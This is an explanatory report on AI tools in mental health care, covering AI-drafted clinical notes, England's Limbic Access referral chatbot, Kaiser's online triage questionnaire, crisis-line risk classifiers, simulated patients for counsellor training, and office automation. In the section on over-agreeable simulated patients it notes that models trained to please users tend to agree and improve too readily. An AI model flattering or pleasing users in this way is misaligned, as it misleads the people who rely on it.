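The evidence for labels that mark inferred text is weaker. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. A label such as "inferred from audio" beside "good eye contact" might work better, because the psychiatrist can usually remember at once whether the patient made good eye contact. Links from each statement to the patient's words also make checking quicker, but neither labels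 nor links can draw attention to what the draft leaves out.

*Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* proposes requiring clinicians to actively confirm or edit the most consequential content. But the annotation experiment suggests that more errors will remain if confirming a sentence takes one click and correcting it takes six.

Checking notes against recordings can reveal omissions and show how many errors clinicians miss. Two reviewers could compare the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of sessions. The sample would have to be large. If 53 of the psychiatrist's 1,500 signed notes contained a serious error, an audit of 50 notes would still have about a one-in-six chance of finding none. The clinic would also have to keep intimate recordings for longer. It could avoid this privacy problem by staging sessions with actors as patients, putting known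 errors into the drafts, and counting how many its clinicians correct.

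## Is AI deciding who gets care first?

In the best-documented cases, no language model decides who gets mental health care first. England's health service uses a chatbot called Limbic Access to collect information for a clinician, who makes the decision. Kaiser Permanente in California has an online questionnaire that sends patients straight to a service, apparently by adding up their scores. The software that reorders the queue on some crisis lines comes closest to deciding who goes first, but it is a classifier, not a language model. Scores and classifiers can still send patients to the wrong place, and the evidence on how often this happens is poor.

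### A referral chatbot in England

NHS Talking Therapies is England's free service for anxiety and depression, and adults can refer themselves. If Denise lived in England and opened her local service's website, a chatbot called Limbic Access might pop up. It would check her age and location and take her contact details, which is enough for a referral. She could then choose to say more about her problems. If she did, she would fill in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a questionnaire about work and social life, answer some screening questions, and describe her difficulties in her own words. In the services studied in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, 2023), about 97% of the chatbot's users gave this extra information.

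The clinician finds all of it in Denise's record before the assessment. The services in the study also used it to book longer assessments for severe or complicated cases and shorter ones for mild cases, and they let patients who had answered everything choose their own appointment. Clinicians still carried out the assessments.

Most of these steps don't need a language model. A simple rule can check a patient's age, and scoring the PHQ-9 takes only addition. The patients in Rollwage's study were referred between November 2021 and August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A classifier could use a patient's answers to estimate which disorder she has, and a language model could ask follow-up questions or summarise what she writes in her own words. But it is unclear which of these the current product does, so the published results may not apply to it. Researchers have also built agents that conduct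 psychiatric intake, including one described in October 2026, but this research doesn't show that clinics have adopted them.

Rollwage compared 21,568 patients who used the chatbot with 43,294 who came to the same nine services by telephone, web form or a doctor's referral. Of those who finished treatment, 58% of the chatbot users recovered, compared with 27.4% of the others. The chatbot probably didn't cause most of such a large difference. Rollwage argues that clinicians did better because they had more information in advance. Yet of the 153 chatbot users who skipped some or all of the clinical questions and finished treatment, 46.9% recovered. The extra information might therefore explain the difference between 46.9% and 58%, but not the difference between 27.4% and 46.9%. The 46.9% is imprecise because the group is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why it is so far above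 27.4%.

A more likely explanation is that people who refer themselves through a website differ from people whose doctor refers them. Rollwage acknowledges that those who referred themselves may have been more motivated, but considers this very unlikely to explain the results, because another study, also by Limbic's own researchers, found higher recovery rates across whole services that used the chatbot. In the 2023 study, Rollwage adjusted for severity using the level of treatment each patient was assigned, which is a crude measure. The study also had no individual data on the age, sex or ethnicity of the comparison group. Seven of its eight authors worked for or advised Limbic and held shares in it.

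Some of the other benefits probably came from how the services used the information. Assessments were 12.7 minutes shorter for chatbot users, but the services had booked shorter slots for mild cases. Chatbot users were also less likely to move to a more or less intensive treatment later (5.8% compared with 10.5%). Rollwage takes this as a sign of more accurate assessment. It may be, but the rate would also be lower if more patients stayed in the wrong treatment.

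Chatbot users waited an average of 15.2 days for an assessment, compared with 17.4 days for other patients, even though the chatbot users were slightly less ill. Rollwage thinks online booking is the likely reason. If a service has a fixed number of appointments, people who book online may take the early ones and leave later ones for sicker patients who telephone. Shorter assessments could free up enough time to prevent this, but the study can't show whether they did.

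A 2024 study compared referrals in 28 services, some of which used the chatbot. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, a summary by Limbic's team, reports that referrals rose by 15% in services with the chatbot and 6% in the control services. A service that used to receive 1,000 referrals would therefore get about 90 more than expected. Referrals rose by 29% among ethnic minorities and 179% among non-binary people, although a large percentage can represent few people when a group is small. The chatbot may have brought in patients who would otherwise have gone without help, but more referrals also mean a longer queue unless the service can treat more people.

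### What NICE recommended

In 2025, NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments and technologies, conditionally recommended Limbic Access and a similar product, Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant. Its guidance, HTE30, lets services use them while more evidence is collected. The committee had ten sources on Limbic and three on Wysa. None of the Wysa data compared patients who used the tool with patients who didn't, and most of the information on both products came from the companies or from authors with ties to them.

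The committee judged the tools low risk, partly because they gather information for a clinician and don't make clinical judgements on their own. Patients can also refer themselves in other ways. This matters for people who speak little English, whom a chatbot may misunderstand, and for people living with domestic violence, who may be afraid to type anything confidential.

Clinical experts told NICE that a tool should not turn patients away before a clinician has assessed them. The companies replied that their products don't automatically exclude anyone. In Rollwage's study, Limbic's chatbot did direct some people elsewhere, but for reasons such as age and location, not symptoms.

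Experts and patients also worried that an algorithm might show the clinician only some of the information and so cause a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a summary opens with Denise's high anxiety score and mentions her overdose at 19 in the last line. The clinician still decides, but the software has influenced what the clinician notices, and automation bias could make further checks less likely. NICE's committee wanted studies that compare assessments with and without the tools, and the experts suggested checking the diagnoses against a gold-standard assessment. No such independent study seems to have come out since.

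Services have little financial reason to wait for one. In NICE's analysis, a tool that saved no time would still be worth its licence fee if each referral produced a health gain of 0.0003 quality-adjusted life years. That is less than three hours of full health, which NICE would value at about £6.

The experts expected clinicians to use any time saved to have better conversations, not to shorten the appointment. In Rollwage's study, however, appointments were shorter. If Denise needs a while before she can talk about her overdose, losing 12 minutes could matter more than having her questionnaire scores in advance.

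Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told NPR in spring 2026 that the company was "deployed across 63%" of Britain's National Health Service and in 13 American states. Harper presumably meant 63% of talking therapy services, because most of the health service does other work. Either way, the figure does not show how many patients use the chatbot or whether a clinician reads what they write.

### Kaiser's online questionnaire

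Kaiser Permanente has used a tool called an E-Visit in Northern California since 2023. It recommends a service within seconds, apparently before a clinician has seen the patient's answers. The National Union of Healthcare Workers, which represents Kaiser's therapists in the region, complained about the tool to state and federal regulators on 20 July 2026 (NUHW, 2026).

Patients log in to Kaiser's website and choose "Anxiety and Depression" from a list of symptoms. They confirm that they live in the region and don't already have a therapist or psychiatrist, then answer up to 15 multiple-choice questions, eight from the PHQ-9 and seven from the GAD-7. The union's evidence includes four completed questionnaires, with symptoms ranging from minimal to severe.

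| Symptoms entered | Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | What the tool offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 1 | Stress management, self-care apps or classes, or contacting a local clinic |
| Mild | 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| Moderate | 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| Severe | 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

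Nothing in these results suggests that the tool uses a language model. Simple scoring rules would be enough to choose among a few prewritten recommendations based on answers to fixed questions. Kaiser has not explained how the tool works, so it might contain something more complicated.

The missing PHQ-9 question is the ninth, which asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. The scores in the severe test are consistent with this omission, because eight questions worth up to 3 points each give a maximum of 24 instead of 27. The tool's opening page tells patients who have thoughts of harming themselves to call their local mental health clinic, and those who may have an emergency to call 911 or go to hospital. A patient who isn't sure her thoughts are serious enough for a phone call might click past this page, although she might have ticked "several days" if the questionnaire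 had included the question.

Researchers often use an eight-question version of the PHQ-9 in surveys because nobody may be available to respond to a worrying answer. That reason is much weaker for a health system directing patients to care. Still, adding the ninth question would not be enough to assess Denise, because it covers only the past two weeks and would miss the overdose she took at 19. The licensed clinicians who used to do this work also took a brief history over the phone, according to NUHW.

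The minimal test ended after four questions, two about depression and two about anxiety. A patient who rarely feels sad or worried but hardly eats or sleeps might be sent to a self-care app without being asked about either problem. The patient with the highest possible scores was offered therapy but was not told how soon it would start. NUHW argues that such a patient may need an urgent appointment within 48 hours or even emergency care. In these four tests, the tool chose a type of service but did not prioritize any patient over another.

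Patients who telephone may reach clerical staff instead. In an earlier complaint, NUHW (2025) objected that these staff had no clinical licence or training. The union says their calls typically last less than three minutes. But their script asks about suicidal thoughts, and staff transfer patients who may be in danger to a licensed clinician. The telephone route appears safer than the online one in this respect.

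### Kaiser's reply and the regulators

Kaiser rejects the union's account. Spokesperson Lena Howland said the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients" or make clinical decisions, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026). Kaiser also said, in a statement quoted by KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, that every screen shows a phone number to reach a live person and that its clerical staff are trained to pass emergencies to clinicians.

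The complaint is about any algorithm that replaces a clinician's judgement, so it applies even if the tool contains no AI, which may well be the case. Kaiser also says that licensed professionals make the clinical decisions, but that depends on whether sending one patient to a therapist and another to an app counts as a clinical decision. Kaiser says in a blog post that a health professional reviews e-visit answers and that patients get a reply within four hours, but the union's screenshots show the mental health recommendations appearing almost at once. The post covers e-visits for about 30 health concerns, so the mental health e-visit may work differently. Or a clinician may review the answers later, when the patient may already have booked an appointment or given up.

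Evidence that the tool has harmed patients is thin. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist on the union's bargaining committee, told CalMatters that her new patients had more serious symptoms because "the app, AI, an algorithm, or an unlicensed telephone operator" had wrongly decided they could wait. She evidently could not tell which had made the decision for each patient, so her claim is hard to check. The union is also negotiating a contract and trying to protect its members' jobs. Kaiser Permanente's *Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, Inc.’s April 28, 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026) to the state regulator says that it met or exceeded California's requirements for access to urgent and non-urgent care throughout 2025. But a health system can meet its waiting-time targets and still see the wrong patients first. Neither side has published what happened to patients after the tool made its recommendation.

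Regulators were already concerned about access to mental health care at Kaiser. California's Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC, 2023) fined the company $50 million and required it to correct its failings. In February 2025, according to NUHW, the department found that Kaiser had not shown enough oversight of suicide-risk screening. A year later, the US Department of Labor announced that Kaiser will pay at least $28.3 million to members and a $2.8 million penalty in a settlement. The settlement resolved several allegations, including that Kaiser had used patients' answers to questionnaires to improperly prevent them from getting care. The announcement doesn't identify the questionnaires.

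In its April report, Kaiser makes two commitments relevant to the E-Visit. It promises to make sure that decisions to refer patients to outside providers don't rest only on how severe the illness is, though in the union's tests the tool seemed to have little information beyond that. It also promises to audit patients' charts for suicide-risk screening, but these audits could miss a patient who took the tool's suggestion of a self-care app and never had an appointment.

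The state regulator confirmed in July 2026 that it was investigating the union's complaint, the first it had received from a union about a health plan's use of algorithms or AI in mental health care. The details are confidential, and the regulator doesn't seem to have announced any action since. On 1 September, the Board of Supervisors in San Francisco, which buys Kaiser coverage for its employees, passed a resolution against Kaiser's contract proposals. The proposals would let the company outsource care, exclude therapists from clinical decisions and refer more patients to AI-based therapy platforms, according to KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026). Four days of mediation in August had ended without an agreement, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands*.

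About 2,400 clinicians joined the one-day strike on 18 March. At Kaiser's Walnut Creek centre, the triage team had shrunk from nine clinicians to three. Romeo (2026), in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients*, writes that automated and algorithmic tools had taken over some of the employees' work and clerical staff had taken over other parts. A health system can therefore replace much of a clinician's triage work with scripts and a scored questionnaire, without a language model.

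In spring 2026, Kaiser was evaluating an AI tool from Limbic but not yet using it. Kaiser doesn't seem to have announced a decision since. In September, it told KALW that it "does not use AI to make clinical decisions or replace licensed clinicians." Kaiser could still use Limbic to collect information, as English services do, without contradicting that statement. If it did, it would matter whether a clinician reads the information before the patient gets a recommendation, and whether the chatbot asks about suicide.

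### One bad night

Any cut-off score can separate patients with almost the same symptoms. On the PHQ-9, a total of 9 usually counts as mild depression and 10 as moderate. On the question about sleep over the past two weeks, "several days" scores 1 and "more than half the days" scores 2. Suppose Denise has slept badly on seven of the past 14 nights and her total is 9. With one more bad night, she would score 10. A service that offered therapy only to people who scored 10 or more would accept her only if she had that extra bad night.

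The total can also put the wrong patient first. Imagine a new father who scores 10, with 3 for poor sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for appetite and 2 for concentration, and a woman who scores 9, with 3 each for low mood, feeling like a failure and thoughts of death. Only the father reaches the cut-off, although most clinicians would want to speak to the woman first. If the questionnaire leaves out the ninth question, which covers thoughts of death, her score falls to 6 while his stays at 10.

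The line between 9 and 10 doesn't seem to make much difference in Kaiser's tool, because scores of 7 and 14 led to the same recommendation. The recommendation changed somewhere between 1 and 7 and again between 14 and 24. Four tests can't show exactly where, especially because the depression and anxiety scores rose together.

Cut-offs are at least consistent and easy to check, while two triage clinicians may disagree about the same patient. The danger is much smaller if the score is used only to set the length of an assessment, as in Rollwage's study, because a clinician will still meet the patient and can correct a misleading score. A service can also have a clinician call everyone who scores near the cut-off, and anyone who reports suicidal thoughts, whatever their score.

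Using a language model to infer Denise's PHQ-9 answers from a conversation would not remove the problem if the clinic kept its cut-off, because the model might give her a 9 on one run and a 10 on the next.

Patients' answers may also be inaccurate. Marcucci-Morris told CalMatters that people with depression often play down their symptoms, and a clinician on the phone may notice signs in a patient's voice that the patient doesn't mention. Rollwage cites earlier research suggesting that people report more severe symptoms to digital tools. Both could be true, because some patients may find it easier to admit symptoms to a screen, while others need someone to notice them and ask again.

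### Crisis lines and false alarms

A crisis line may have more people waiting than counsellors to answer them. Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service, has used machine learning to move texters who seem to be at high risk up the queue. A classifier estimates the risk from a person's first messages, and a human counsellor then replies. Developers can build such a classifier from a language model, but it still returns only a risk level.

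Even a good classifier raises many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose 10,000 people each send a crisis line one message, and 100 of them are in immediate danger. The table shows three invented settings for the line's classifier, from one that flags only the clearest cases to one that flags almost any sign of danger.

| Setting | People in danger it flags | People in danger it misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
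|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (flags 60% of those in danger and 2% of the others) | 60 | 40 | 198 | 23% |
| Medium (90% and 10%) | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| Loose (98% and 30%) | 98 | 2 | 2,970 | 3% |

At the medium setting, the classifier correctly classifies 90% of the people who write, yet only one flag in 12 is correct, because it flags 90 of the 100 people in immediate danger and 990 of the 9,900 who are not. If only 10 people in 10,000 were in danger, about one flag in 112 would be correct. Overall accuracy is a misleading way to advertise such a tool, since software that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate in the first example but would miss every person in danger.

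How much false alarms matter depends on how the line uses the flags. If a flag only changes the order of the queue, it can be useful even when it is usually wrong. Suppose 100 people are waiting and one is in immediate danger. If counsellors answered in order of arrival, that person would be about 50th on average. With the medium setting and flagged people answered first, they would be about sixth if the classifier flagged them. If it missed them, they would be about 55th, slightly later than before, because about ten people in less danger would have moved ahead.

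If flags from the same classifier automatically sent the police to people's homes, the police would visit 11 people who were not in immediate danger for every one who was. Some of those people might then be afraid to ask for help again. A sensible helpline would therefore have a counsellor talk to the person before sending the police.

Refusing care based on a low score is also risky, because the people the classifier misses may never speak to a counsellor who could notice the mistake. The line may not find out either, since it often doesn't know what happened to people after the conversation ended. To estimate how many people the classifier misses, the line could have counsellors assess a random sample of conversations, including many rated low risk, without seeing the software's ratings.

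## Can practice with simulated patients make better counsellors?

Crisis lines and universities use language models to play the patient, so that trainees can practise before they meet anyone in distress. In a randomised study of 94 novices, those who got automated feedback on their practice later showed more empathy than those who only practised, but this was in a chat with another simulated patient. No independent study seems to have followed trainees into work with real clients, and simulated patients tend to open up and improve faster than real patients do.

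### How to build a simulated patient

A simulated patient is usually a general-purpose language model with written instructions that specify a case, what to disclose and when, and a conversational style. A second model may then give the trainee feedback.

*Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that researchers still use for comparison. Two clinical psychologists wrote its 106 cases, inspired by summaries of therapy transcripts. Each case is a diagram from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The diagram might connect a patient's history and her belief that she is unlovable to a recent event, the thought it set off, and what she then felt and did. GPT-4 played the patient in one of six styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, prone to tangents, or "pleasing" (overly agreeable).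 The trainee tried to work out the diagram from the conversation, then compared her version with the original.

This kind of feedback needs no second model, but it cannot show the trainee whether she interrupted or sounded cold. Wang and colleagues asked 20 experts and 13 trainees to try the system. The experts found it more realistic than GPT-4 given only a general description of a patient. The trainees felt that their skills had improved, but the study did not test this.

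CARE, a system from Stanford University, relies more on rules of behaviour. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for several of its simulated patients. One is Katrina, a depressed 24-year-old who has thought about stepping in front of a bus. The model is told to joke about these thoughts, doubt that help will work, and avoid explicit talk of suicide unless the trainee raises it. It is also told to open up gradually if the trainee shows empathy and patience. A trainee who never asks about suicide may therefore finish the session without learning how serious Katrina's thoughts are, as could happen with a real patient.

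CARE's feedback comes from a smaller model that researchers trained on experts' comments about counselling chats. The model points out strengths and weaknesses in each of the trainee's replies, explains them, and suggests another wording where a reply could improve.

### Crisis lines, courses and pilots

The Trevor Project, an American charity that runs a crisis service for LGBTQ young people, was among the first to use such a tool. According to Hepburn's *Flight Simulators for Mental Health*, Google gave the charity $2.7 million and lent it nearly 30 employees for six months. Volunteers practised with two simulated young people, Drew and Riley, before moving on to role-plays with human trainers. *Time* magazine listed the simulator among its best inventions of 2021.

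Two former Trevor Project employees founded ReflexAI in 2022 to sell similar simulations. Its customers include crisis centres in Oregon and Washington State. Hepburn also reported, before the 2024 American election, that the Veterans Crisis Line was about to introduce the simulations for new recruits and its more than 1,200 existing responders.

Universities have put simulated patients into ordinary courses too. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2026) describes VirCo, a virtual client for German students of online counselling. Experts created its seven characters from email counselling sessions and forum posts. Students can ask a trainer, a classmate or a language model for feedback, and some of the chats are formal assessments.

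A doctoral course in California used CARE from September 2024 to March 2025, with mixed results. *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* (Converse, Louie and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructors at first required students to practise with the simulated patients, but made this optional in the second week because students had concerns. Of the 25 students who completed the final survey, 20 complained that the software did not detect pauses in speech, 14 found the patients not realistic enough, and 22 worried that AI would replace support from their peers. Earlier in the course, nine students had rated AI feedback on their role-plays as less helpful than feedback from classmates. However, they valued the back-and-forth conversation with simulated patients, which the course's video exercises could not offer.

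CBT Trainer, an app from University College London, has less of a track record. In *An AI-Driven Virtual Patient Platform (CBT Trainer)*, published in March 2026, Zhang, Saunders and colleagues describe a pilot in which 59 trainees used the app voluntarily for about a month. It offers six simulated patients and scores trainees against professional competence scales during the conversation. Half of the trainees spent less than about 45 minutes in role-plays, although a few practised for hours.

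Only 31 trainees answered the questions about their skills. Thirty of them said the app had improved their assessment skills, but only one reported better cultural competence and none reported better ethical decision-making. They rated it 5.9 out of 10 compared with traditional role-play, a mildly favourable score. Zhang helped develop the app, and the pilot did not independently test the trainees' skills.

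Trainees can also ask ChatGPT to play a client. In *Learning Through Simulation* (Akkurt, Maurya and Brown, 2025), trainees felt safe practising this way but said they needed to write detailed instructions to make the client realistic.

### The trial of 94 novices

The best evidence on skills comes from *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of 94 people recruited online in the United States and Britain. Most had studied psychology, social work or a related subject, and all had less than a year of counselling experience.

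Each participant joined a 75-minute video call and typed to three patients simulated by CARE. Before training, they took a ten-minute test with a man who felt abandoned after the holidays. They then practised for 20 minutes with a veteran who wanted to see his children again. During this practice, a randomly assigned group could also read CARE's feedback on their replies, while the others only practised. Finally, both groups took another ten-minute test, without feedback, with a young adult who had low self-esteem.

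Louie and colleagues measured the share of each participant's replies with strong empathy, strong questions or strong reflections, which restate what the client has communicated. They also measured the share with poor suggestions, such as unwelcome advice. The table gives the changes between the two tests in percentage points. The figures in brackets are Cohen's *d*, which expresses a change relative to the usual variation in scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

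| Share of replies with | Practice only | Practice and feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15 (0.72) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

The clearest result is for empathy, which fell among people who only practised and rose slightly in the feedback group. The rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be.

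The evidence for the other skills is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Louie and colleagues report that the feedback group improved in reflections and questions, but the differences between the groups in these skills could easily be due to chance. The feedback group's gain in reflections had a *p*-value of 0.034. Louie and colleagues did not count a change in confidence with a lower *p*-value, 0.021, as significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the gain in reflections should not count either.

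Louie and colleagues offer two explanations for why empathy fell without feedback. First, the simulated patients were instructed to resist advice, so participants learned to give less of it. But the patients responded no differently to empathy, so participants had no reason to keep showing it. Second, the last patient was less forthcoming about feelings, which led people to ask for information instead. The second explanation could account for part of the fall, but not for the difference between the groups, because both met the same patient. Both groups also practised with AI, so the trial does not prove that practice alone makes people less empathetic.

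Practice alone also raised people's confidence in their listening skills by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7, even as their empathy scores fell. This is a reason for caution about the studies of Patient-Ψ and CBT Trainer, which relied on trainees' own views of their progress. This weakness is common. *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* notes that researchers still judge many virtual-patient systems mainly on usability, satisfaction or apparent realism.

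### A coach and an examiner with the same training

Louie and colleagues used language models to score participants' skills in their trial. They trained small models to label each reply, then checked the labels partly against three counselling experts' judgements of 370 replies. The models' F1 scores (1 is perfect) were 0.78 for strong questions, 0.74 for strong empathy, 0.68 for poor suggestions and 0.56 for strong reflections.

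Random labelling errors would mostly make a real improvement harder to detect. A bigger concern is that the scoring models and the feedback model were trained on the same expert comments. If those comments favoured phrases such as "It sounds like you're feeling", the feedback would encourage participants to use them, and the scoring models would score them higher for it. The participants might have become more empathetic, or they might only have picked up the favoured style. People whose feedback contained more examples of strong empathy scored higher for empathy afterwards, which is consistent with either explanation. Having experts score every chat without knowing which group it came from would help to distinguish between the two.

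Participants noticed some faults in the feedback. One, who had experience with substance use, objected that it kept recommending empathy when she would have been calling child protection services. A counsellor who learned only from this model might listen warmly but be slow to act when a child is in danger. Another participant got suggestions on six of seven replies and felt that nothing would ever be right. Some found the feedback contradicted itself from one reply to the next.

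Louie, Converse and colleagues tested ways to make students think harder about feedback in the California course. After each practice session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities, which came with or without AI feedback and asked about either the whole session or particular replies. Students gave the highest ratings to AI feedback with questions about particular replies, scoring its learning value at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for questions about the whole session without feedback. When students compared their own reply with the AI's, they usually combined the two (10 of 17 cases). They copied the AI's version five times and kept their original twice.

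Yet students used fewer strong questions in the practice session after this favourite activity. The researchers suggest that students may have been trying techniques that the scoring did not cover. The drop could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested several skills and this result only just reached significance. Software faults also affected many sessions in the comparison condition. The experiment had only 25 students, but it adds to the doubt that the feedback students like best improves their skills most.

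### How simulated patients differ from people

In the trial of 94 novices, about nine in ten found each simulated patient authentic. But most had met few real patients, so they had little basis for judging.

In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) compared 64 chats in which a student played the client with 74 in which a language model did. Both sets used the same case studies, and a classifier labelled every sentence. The students playing clients used 59% of their sentences to explore the problem, compared with 45% for the simulated clients. The simulated clients revealed the problem described in their instructions sooner and moved on to solutions, which took up 18% of their sentences, compared with 11% of the students'.

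Trainees also did less to steer or structure the conversation with simulated clients, doing so in 12% of their sentences, compared with 23% with human clients. Simulated clients may therefore give trainees less practice at guiding someone who rambles, falls silent or changes the subject. However, some of the trainees who practised with the model came from another university, which may explain part of the difference. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, is also far behind current ones.

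The human clients in that study were students playing a part, and Zhang and colleagues point out that students sometimes go easy on their classmates in role-plays. The simulated client therefore disclosed its problems faster than people who may already have been making things easy for the trainee.

In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play depressed patients. They tested each model with two methods for simulating patients, Patient-Ψ and the one behind CARE's patients, and compared the results with conversations between people. The human patients wrote an average of 18 words per message, while the simulated ones wrote between 64 and 319, depending on the set-up.

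The simulated patients also got better too fast. Hoang and colleagues had a model sort each message by whether the patient was stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect on it, or showing a change in thoughts or feelings. At every point in the first 16 messages, more than 40% of the human patients were still stuck. The simulated patients began to leave this stage by about the third message, and their mood soon turned from negative to positive. They rarely sent the neutral or filler messages that are common in human conversation, such as "ok" or "I guess".

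Larger models were not reliably more realistic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored lower than the smaller gpt-oss-20b with both methods, and the best result came from one of the smallest models tested. Hoang and colleagues suspect that more capable models sound too coherent and self-aware for someone in distress. They did not test the newest models, but their results suggest that using a stronger model may not make simulated patients more realistic.

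These findings also have limits. The human conversations came from actors and paid volunteers because real therapy sessions are private. A language model played the counsellor in the simulated conversations, which may have affected how quickly the patients improved, although the findings held when the researchers used a different model. In an independent check, twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of excerpts, and the majority's choice of the more realistic one usually matched the benchmark's ranking. They described the less realistic patients as too polished, too articulate and too quick to propose solutions.

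### When the patient is too easy to please

Suppose Denise's therapist, while still a student, practises with a simulated patient who sleeps badly and feels low. After two minutes, she suggests a regular bedtime. The patient thanks her, promises to start that night and says he already feels more hopeful. She learns from this that quick advice works, but when she tries it with Denise years later, Denise says "Yeah, maybe", and the overdose never comes up.

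Such over-agreeable patients appear to be common, partly because developers train general-purpose models to please users. *PatientAct* (2026) summarises earlier research in which simulated clients disclosed too readily, accepted a therapist's new way of seeing things without resistance, and resolved their main problems in one session. Testers of an early version of CBT Trainer also found that its patients revealed too much too quickly, so its developers changed the patients' responses before the pilot.

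The trial of 94 novices offers some evidence that trainees learn from how a simulated patient reacts. Both groups made fewer poor suggestions after meeting patients who resisted advice, and feedback made almost no difference to this. Trainees might just as easily learn to give more bad advice if the patient welcomed it. One participant continued with a questionable approach because the patient responded openly, even though the feedback model had flagged the participant's suggestion that the patient speak to a religious leader. No experiment seems to have assigned trainees to agreeable or resistant patients and compared what they learned.

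An agreeable patient is especially risky for practice in suicide assessment. If the patient mentions an overdose unprompted in the second message, the trainee can complete the assessment without asking a difficult question. She may get a good score and feel ready for a crisis line, where a caller might say only that he is tired of everything.

Developers have begun to build simulated patients who are harder to help. PatientAct's clients reveal more only as their trust in the therapist grows, and *Beyond Compliance* (2026) trains a model on conversations with resistant clients. But constant resistance is also unrealistic. One participant in Louie and colleagues' trial said that by the third or fourth suggestion, most real people would say it was a good idea just to end the discussion. Patient-Ψ's "pleasing" style comes closer to this behaviour. A realistic version would agree to everything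 in the first session and return for the second having done none of it, so that trainees learn to check what a patient's agreement means.

### From practice to real callers

The closest thing to a test with real people comes from ReflexAI, which sells the simulations. *Increased Practice Simulations and Feedback Results in Stronger 988 Counselor Performance* covers 174 counsellors at a crisis centre in Washington State and 41,993 of their conversations with people in crisis. Counsellors who had completed at least eight simulations got the top overall rating in 17% more conversations than those who had completed fewer than four. The differences were 18% for suicide-risk screening and 16% for empathy.

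These figures do not show that the simulations caused the better ratings. ReflexAI does not report assigning counsellors at random, and those who did more simulations may have been keener or better supported. It is also unclear whether they did the simulations before the conversations that ReflexAI counted. AI models in another ReflexAI product rated all the conversations. As in the trial of 94 novices, the training and the scoring may have rewarded the same habits of speech, whether or not callers felt better understood.

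Even longer studies tend to assess trainees only in simulations. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, a one-year randomised trial, examines medical students' performance in simulated encounters.

A crisis centre could run a better test without much disruption. If it cannot give every recruit the simulations at once, it could randomly assign recruits to start them in the first month or the third. Experienced counsellors could then score a sample of calls from the second month, without knowing which group each recruit was in, and check whether the recruit asked directly about suicide. The centre could also ask callers who agreed to a follow-up whether they had felt understood.

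## Which office tasks are being automated?

Clinicians use language models for much of the paperwork around a session, from emails to insurance claims, but almost nobody outside the companies that sell the software has measured the benefit. The most serious risk is that a tool that helps a clinic get paid could make patients look sicker than they are, although nobody seems to have tested how often this happens in mental health records.

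| Task | What the model receives | What it produces | Who checks it | Evidence beyond vendors' claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and emails | Brief instructions, sometimes a note | A draft | The clinician | Surveys of use |
| Homework sheets | A topic and the patient's age or problem | An exercise or explanation | The clinician | Surveys of use |
| Summaries of long records | Years of notes and letters | A page or two | The clinician, if there is time | Surveys of use, a few tests of wording |
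| Treatment plans | Diagnosis, scores, recent notes | Goals, methods, target dates | The clinician, sometimes the insurer | Surveys of use |
| Billing codes | The note | Diagnosis and procedure codes | A coder or the clinician, possibly nobody | Claims data from general medicine |
| Prior approval and appeals | The record, the insurer's criteria, any refusal | A letter to the insurer | The clinician or office staff | Apparently none in mental health |
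| Compliance scans | Notes, usually before billing | A list of missing or inconsistent entries | Compliance staff | Apparently none |
| Session quality scores | A recording or transcript | Ratings of the therapist's skills | A supervisor | Very little |

### Letters, homework and summaries

Drafting emails, homework assignments and reports is among the most common uses, according to Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, quoted in an NPR story published by Michigan Public. These uses are also fairly safe, because the therapist can read the whole draft in a minute or two. But she still has to check that it suits the patient. A standard worksheet on insomnia may suggest sleep restriction, which means spending less time in bed to sleep more soundly. This often makes people drowsier at first, which could be dangerous for a patient like Denise, who drives passengers.

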